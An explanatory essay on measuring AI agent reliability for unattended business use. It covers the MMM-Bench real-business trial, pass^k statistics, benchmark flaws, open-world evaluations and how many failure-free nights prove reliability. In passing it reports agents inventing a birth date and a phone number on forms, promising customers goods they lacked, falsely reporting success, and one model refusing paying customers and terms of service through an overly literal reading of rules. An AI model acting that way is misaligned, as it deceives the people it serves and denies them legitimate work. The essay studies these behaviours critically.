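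The newest and largest of these trials is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, published in December 2026. Three models each devised and started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, payment processing, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent could start sub-agents. The agents could not send unsolicited sales messages, which ruled out the worst behaviour in the Bottleneck Labs trials. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

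The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money. The last two rows of this table assume that a business's loss is what it spent minus what it earned:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $18 and $254 | $95 and $503 | $130 and $311 |
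| Average spending per business | $89 | $342 | $282 |
| Revenue per dollar spent | $0 | $0.41 | $0.09 |

Claude Fable 5.2's best sellers were reports that builders need for energy permits ($316) and same-day printed funeral programmes ($338). The funeral business also lost the most of the 15, at $503. Heavy advertising pushed Fable into second place overall, according to Faisal.

GPT-6.2 Astra won the ranking without selling anything. Its advertising came to just $65 for each business. It would not agree to the terms of service that websites required, and it turned away paying customers because it took the 24-hour delivery rule too literally. According to Faisal, Andon Labs attributed the win to Astra's calculation that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Andon Labs added that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, as 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports.

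The scoring made that pessimism pay. If a business spends S dollars and earns r dollars for each one it spends, then

profit = (r − 1) × S

When revenue per dollar spent (r) is below 1, every extra dollar spent increases the loss. No model averaged an r above 0.41, so the ranking mostly rewarded low spending. An agent that spent nothing would have broken even and finished ahead of all 15 businesses. Ranked by r, Fable comes first and Astra last.

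Vending-Bench 2 avoids this problem by charging a daily fee that bankrupts an idle agent before the year ends. A real-money trial could do the same by charging each business rent. It could also require a minimum number of sales before ranking an agent by profit, similar to how EcoAgent-Bench scores an agent by the weaker of its results on spending and saving.

The trial's rules allowed no human help, but Astra filed 21 requests for it. Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the other two sent to a person, but it was also less honest. It twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false date of birth. Counting only human interventions would favour Neon, because inventing a birth date is one way to avoid asking for help.

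The losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, model calls cost about $5.56 per agent per hour of the trial. At that rate, 15 businesses over 77 hours would have cost about $6,400, more than twice the $2,742 they lost. This is only a rough estimate because the models and harnesses were different.

### Why 77 hours is too short

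Twelve sales in 77 hours are too few for a reliable ranking. If Neon had made two more sales like its one for $128, its five businesses would have lost a total of $1,026, almost the same as Fable's $1,013. The results also depend on the time of year. Santa Picked Up, one of Fable's businesses, made four of the 12 sales and would presumably have made none in June.

New businesses also pay for advertising before they know which advertisements work. All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Fable sold to 1.7% of the people who clicked, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run campaign, according to Faisal. If Fable had reached 4% with the same clicks and average order, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698. The combined loss of its five businesses would have fallen from $1,013 to about $70, before the cost of filling the extra orders. A month of testing advertisements might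 or might not be enough for an agent to make that improvement. Andon Labs concludes that leading models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The results support the first claim, at least over three days, but the second depends on improvements that the trial was too short to observe.

A three-day trial is also too short to expose an agent to most of the operational problems that build up in longer service. A 90-day access key won't expire, the first monthly bill won't arrive, and customers will have had little time to dispute a charge with their bank. Some silent failures in Wu's personal-assistant service went unnoticed for weeks, so a similar failure in one of these businesses could easily have stayed hidden until after the trial. Luna needed a reminder of its own attendance policy about four months into running its shop, long after a three-day trial would have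 ended.

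## What a test score says about unattended service

Few owners can test an agent in their own business for months, so most will judge it by benchmark scores. The usual score is an average success rate, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that it too often comes from a single run. An average is useful to someone who reads every result and can ask for another attempt. The shop's owner, asleep at 2 a.m., can do neither and needs to know how consistently the agent will get the same job right from night to night.

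### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For one task with success probability p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If the agent gets the nightly reconciliation right 90% of the time, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight nights, but it will succeed on all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt, as a programmer can by running tests on several versions of a program. It is little help with refunds, because a later correct run doesn't undo an earlier mistake.

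Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. Raising the average score to the power k gives the wrong pass^k if the agent's success rate varies between tasks. Suppose two agents both average 90%. One succeeds 90% of the time on every task, so its pass^8 is 43%. The other always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%.

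Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured this on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, checks the final records with code and fails an agent that makes unwanted changes. They ran 18 models 20 times on each task. These are four of the results:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
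| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, its pass^20 (the share of tasks on which it succeeded all 20 times) would have been 0.03%. An owner who saw only the single-attempt averages would have no reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra to Kimi K3, because the two are almost level, but Astra's pass^20 was 2.7 times as high.

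Testers estimate pass^k from n attempts, c of them successful, as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 18 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate of pass^8 is 35%. Simply raising 18/20 to the eighth power gives 43%, a method that comes out too high on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formula assumes earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. Thinkingbox resets its databases before each attempt, but the shop's agent starts each night from the previous night's notes, so one bad night can cause another.

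Pass^k also needs a large set of tasks. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests agents on Chinese chess, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass^3 of 5.9% on 119 cases. On random subsets of ten cases, its pass^3 was zero about half the time.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how to divide a testing budget between more tasks and more attempts. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

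variance = (τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of success rates between tasks and w is the average variance between attempts at one task. If both are 0.12, then 1,000 runs spread over 50 tasks give a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, and 1,000 runs spread over 200 tasks give 2.7. More attempts shrink only the second term, and they can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The shop's owner has just one job for the agent, though, and would learn more from many attempts at that job than from any benchmark average.

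### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a success rate also leaves out how an agent fails. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
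| | Choice of actions | Whether attempts use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether attempts take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with tool faults, relative to success without |
| | Environment | Success with renamed fields or new date formats, relative to success without |
| | Wording | Success with reworded instructions, relative to the originals |
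| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The outcome measure for a task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

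where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It equals 1 if every attempt succeeds and 0 if half do. The formula compares the variance of the results, p(1 − p), with its largest possible value, 0.25. An agent that succeeds four times in five has p = 0.8 and a consistency of only 0.6² = 0.36.

An agent that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score of 1, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate consistency from capability. A better agent can therefore get a lower score. If an agent goes from never succeeding at a task to succeeding 80% of the time, its consistency drops from 1 to 0.36, while its chance of five successes in a row rises from zero to 33%.

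The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's 165 research and file-handling questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service simulation. Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected faults. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

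Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order.

Calibration and safety improved more. Recent models, especially Claude models, gave confidence ratings closer to their real success rates, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Discrimination, which is how well confidence ratings separate successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' ratings identified failed tasks no better than chance. Suppose the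 shop's agent succeeds on nine nights in ten and reports 90% confidence every morning. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the owner decide which summary to check.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample, that they used only one harness on each, and that a model judged safety. They also call their choice of measures partly subjective. They set the temperature to zero where possible, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in use.

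The small overall gain also partly reflects how the score works. Most models were already near the maximum for faults and data formats, although the fault result may be due in large part to how few faults the agents saw. These two measures make up two-ninths of the overall score, so that part could hardly rise. The choice and order of actions make up another ninth, and few owners care what order an agent runs its queries in. The trend is therefore weak evidence that agents have become only slightly more dependable at a given job. The low outcome consistency is better evidence that they still vary too much from run to run, particularly since measurements from five attempts tend to overstate consistency. An agent with a true p of 0.8 would average 0.49 instead of 0.36.

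One objection is that these measures won't matter once agents are capable enough, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this would hold at perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how usable they are. If an agent always fails on half-refunded orders, the owner can handle those by hand and leave the rest to the agent, but if it fails on a random tenth of orders, the owner has to check them all. Thinkingbox supports this reply, since Astra and Kimi K3 differ so much in pass^20. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that perfect accuracy will stay out of reach because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, but this is less convincing for the shop, because its nightly job doesn't get harder when a new benchmark comes out.

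The study also deliberately excludes uptime and repair time, which the researchers attribute to the infrastructure that serves the model. An agent could get full marks on all twelve measures and still be offline for a week after a server restart.

### How benchmark scores mislead

Some test tasks are flawed. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports flaws in 25 of the same 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

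Those averages imply a pass^5 of under 2% on the flawed tasks. This may be partly because the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which would make it harder to find flaws that let agents pass when they should fail.

The airline tasks have such flaws too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of them, because the correct outcome is often to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. The agent's pass^k is also 38% for any k. If both studies used the same version of the tasks, that pass^k would have beaten the 13 models' average of 20.8%.

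The test's software can also have defects. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists missing programs and wrong file paths among the common ones. An agent that fails because of such a defect may still be able to do the task.

**A published score may not apply if the shop runs the same model in a different harness.** Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which tool errors accounted for half or more of failed tasks, and in which adding a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. A solution that passes a test may also be unacceptable in practice. In one study they cite, software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks.

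**The test world reacts too little to what the agent does.** Simulated customers in Thinkingbox are cooperative and never change their goals. Some of τ-bench's customers push for exceptions to the airline's policy, and Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 tasks with such customers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both old models, had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio. Still, real customers would soon learn which agent gives in, and a test that resets between runs can't show how many more would then ask for the same refund.

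### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers instead study a few long, real tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls these open-world evaluations and lists five typical features. The agent works with live services or users, and the task would take a person days or weeks. Each evaluation has only one or a few tasks, people may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and the researchers read the agent's records closely rather than relying on one score. The paper's examples include Project Vend, in which Claude ran an office shop.

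In their own first trial, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent passed these checks to sub-agents and shortened its memory files unprompted, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

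The records also showed behaviour that a pass-or-fail score would have missed. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up. It had been willing to ask for help with a login, so the researchers could not easily predict whether it would ask for help or invent an answer. They had also told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

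The agent needed five interventions in ten days, or one every two days. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four to Apple's rules or to infrastructure, including a crash of the OpenClaw program. They count only one as avoidable, when the agent couldn't find login details it already had. This is a fair way to measure what the model can do, but all five count when assessing unattended operation, because a program crash stops the work whoever is to blame.

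Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in, so readers can make their own count. The results should also include the cost of that help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines cost per success as total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and human review, divided by the number of successes. Suppose the shop's agent costs $1.50 a night to run and succeeds on 27 of 30 nights. Each success costs $1.67 if only the model is counted. If the owner also spends ten minutes every morning checking the summary, at $20 an hour, each success costs $5.37.

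Open-world evaluations expose agents to obstacles that no benchmark designer thought of, and they can give early warning of what agents will soon do routinely. But they aren't repeatable and don't allow fair comparison. Nobody can rerun Apple's review under identical conditions, and with one run per model, luck can outweigh any difference between models. Experts need time to read the records and may still miss things. One success shows that an agent can do a task but reveals little about how often it would, since even an agent that fails 95% of the time could succeed on its only attempt.

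### How many clean nights are enough

Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents in general have no agreed definition of failure or range of conditions, because they can meet almost any request or website. The shop's job is narrow enough to have both. A night counts as a failure if the agent issues a wrong refund or doesn't deliver a correct summary by 6 a.m., and the conditions are the shop's usual order volume and its current software suppliers.

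For evidence, the owner could count nights without a failure. If the agent fails each night with probability f, independently of other nights, the chance of n clean nights is (1 − f)ⁿ. The owner can reject, with 95% confidence, any f that would make n clean nights less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

f = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The exact numbers are:

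| Highest acceptable failure rate per night | Clean nights needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | One month |
| 5% | 59 | Two months |
| 1% | 299 | Ten months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Eight years |

If one night fails, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 473 nights instead of 299. An agent's true failure rate also has to be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would complete 300 nights without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

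Published tests fall far short of this. A model that succeeds on all 20 attempts at a Thinkingbox task could still fail it up to 14% of the time. After five successes in five attempts, as in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, a model could still fail up to 45% of the time.

The owner could save time by replaying the last 300 nights of orders with the refunds held back. That would test whether the agent matches orders correctly, but not whether it handles an expired key or a full disk. Running ten copies of the agent for 30 nights wouldn't be equivalent to 300 nights either, because all ten may fail on the same night if the payment company renames a column. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

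Someone also has to check that nights with no reported failures actually had none. Agents often report success when they have failed, and one failure in Wu's personal-assistant service stayed hidden for 60 days. The owner would need to compare every night's refunds and totals with the payment company's records, preferably using ordinary code. Public lists of AI incidents are no substitute, because they seldom record how many hours agents ran or tasks they completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate incident rates from them.

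**Updates make the evidence out of date.** Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, because the old results may no longer hold. If the shop's provider replaces the model every four months, the owner can collect at most about 120 clean nights on each version, which is enough to support a limit of 2.5% but not 1%. The agent's own notes also change every night, so the system on night 300 differs from the one on night 1 even if nobody has updated anything. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version.

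**A test can miss rare, severe failures.** A late email and a refund to every customer each count as one failed night. Suppose the email is late on 1% of nights and costs the shop $5, while the mass refund has a 0.1% chance per night and costs $50,000. The late emails cost an average of 5 cents a night and the mass refund $50. But a 300-night test has a 74% chance of including no mass refund, so it would probably miss the failure that costs the shop more.

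Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. According to Rabanser and colleagues, US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by counting flight hours would take about three billion hours without one. For the shop, limiting the damage is more practical. If the harness caps refunds at $200 a night, a faulty agent can't lose $50,000 overnight, however often it fails.

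### The Safety Report's February 2026 judgement

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's abilities and risks by more than 100 experts, concluded in February 2026 that "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible". According to the report, most experts agreed that AI could not carry out multi-day projects independently. The review used evidence published before December 2025, when the best agents had a 50% time horizon of just over two hours.

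The judgement about multi-day projects is now out of date. Recent models can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a work week. An agent got an app through Apple's ten-day review with little help, and agents in MMM-Bench ran real businesses for 77 hours, though at a loss.

The judgement about reliability has held up better. Claude Opus 5 attempted each of Thinkingbox's tasks 20 times and succeeded every time on fewer than half of them, though they typically take only four to nine actions. Andon Market, one of the real businesses, had been open for about five months by September, half the time needed to confirm a 1% nightly failure rate. Its agent had human staff and had already made several known mistakes.
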